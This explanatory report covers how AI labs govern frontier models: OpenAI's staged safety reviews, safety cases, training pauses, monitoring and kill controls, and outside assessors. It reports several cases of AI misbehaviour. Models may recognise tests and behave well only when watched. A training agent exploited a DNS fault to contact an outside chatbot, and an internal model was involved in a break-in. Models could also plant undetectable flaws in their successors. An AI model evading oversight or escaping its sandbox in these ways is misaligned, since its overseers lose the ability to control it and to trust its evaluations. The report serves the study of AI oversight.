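It is less clear that a different group of managers would have made the same choice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The leaders who can stop a launch are therefore also responsible for the company's growth.

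A failed alignment test is also more informative than a passed one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models that recognize when they are being tested. Such a model might behave well only while it believes someone is evaluating it, but it has no obvious reason to behave worse than usual.

A pass is even weaker evidence of safety when a company keeps trying until a model passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing, and a company trains up to five unsafe versions, stopping if one passes. If the results are independent, there is a 67% chance that one will pass. The company can reduce this risk by changing the tests between attempts or by hiding some of them from its engineers. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra prevented one release, but whether it had a lasting benefit depends on whether OpenAI corrected the faults or only found a model whose faults the tests missed.

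### Reviews before a model reaches the public

In November OpenAI described a longer series of checkpoints in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model now has to pass a safety review before each move to wider use, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
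|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organizations use it | Alignment, automated filters and later investigation |

Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier work in Codex. Before a public launch, the company runs more tests, reviews alerts from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

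The company also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so approval doesn't yet depend on an argument as rigorous as those in aviation.

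Early reviews give an approver more influence than a single decision at launch. A reviewer who finds deception before internal use can send the model back for more training while its developers can still change it relatively easily and no customer is waiting for it.

### What a release review can't reach

A model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. The main model in the July break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review for public release would not have examined it.

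Internal deployment has its own risks. According to 日本時事新聞, models at this stage can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. A model that staff use to write training code can also introduce a flaw into its successor. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such a flaw may be impossible to detect later, and that correcting it may require retraining the successor.

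Rules that begin at public release don't cover most of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to legal requirements including the EU's AI Act, applies its risk processes to models OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. The November reviews go further by covering the step from research to internal use, but they come after much of the training, when a model may already have acted thousands of times.

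On September 20, during training on a search task, an agent found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped only after two and a half hours.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Monitoring software also stops a job automatically if it detects internet access. For dangers that develop in minutes, the company now relies on software instead of a person to stop the job, and people investigate afterwards.

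OpenAI has also interrupted the loop itself. In August, after the July break-in and early evidence that its next major model might have critical cyberattack abilities, the company announced that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents stronger safeguards as a guide to the pace of development. Unlike a release decision, a pause also protects against what a model might do during training, but every extra week delays the company's next product.

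### Letting outsiders in

AI companies currently run most of these checks on themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and warns that a system able to build its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access to internal systems comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

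On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under an agreement with the White House, and Mowshowitz considers that claim plausible.

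According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has committed to testing whether staff understand the work they approve. Giving assessors access also doesn't guarantee that the public can check their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.
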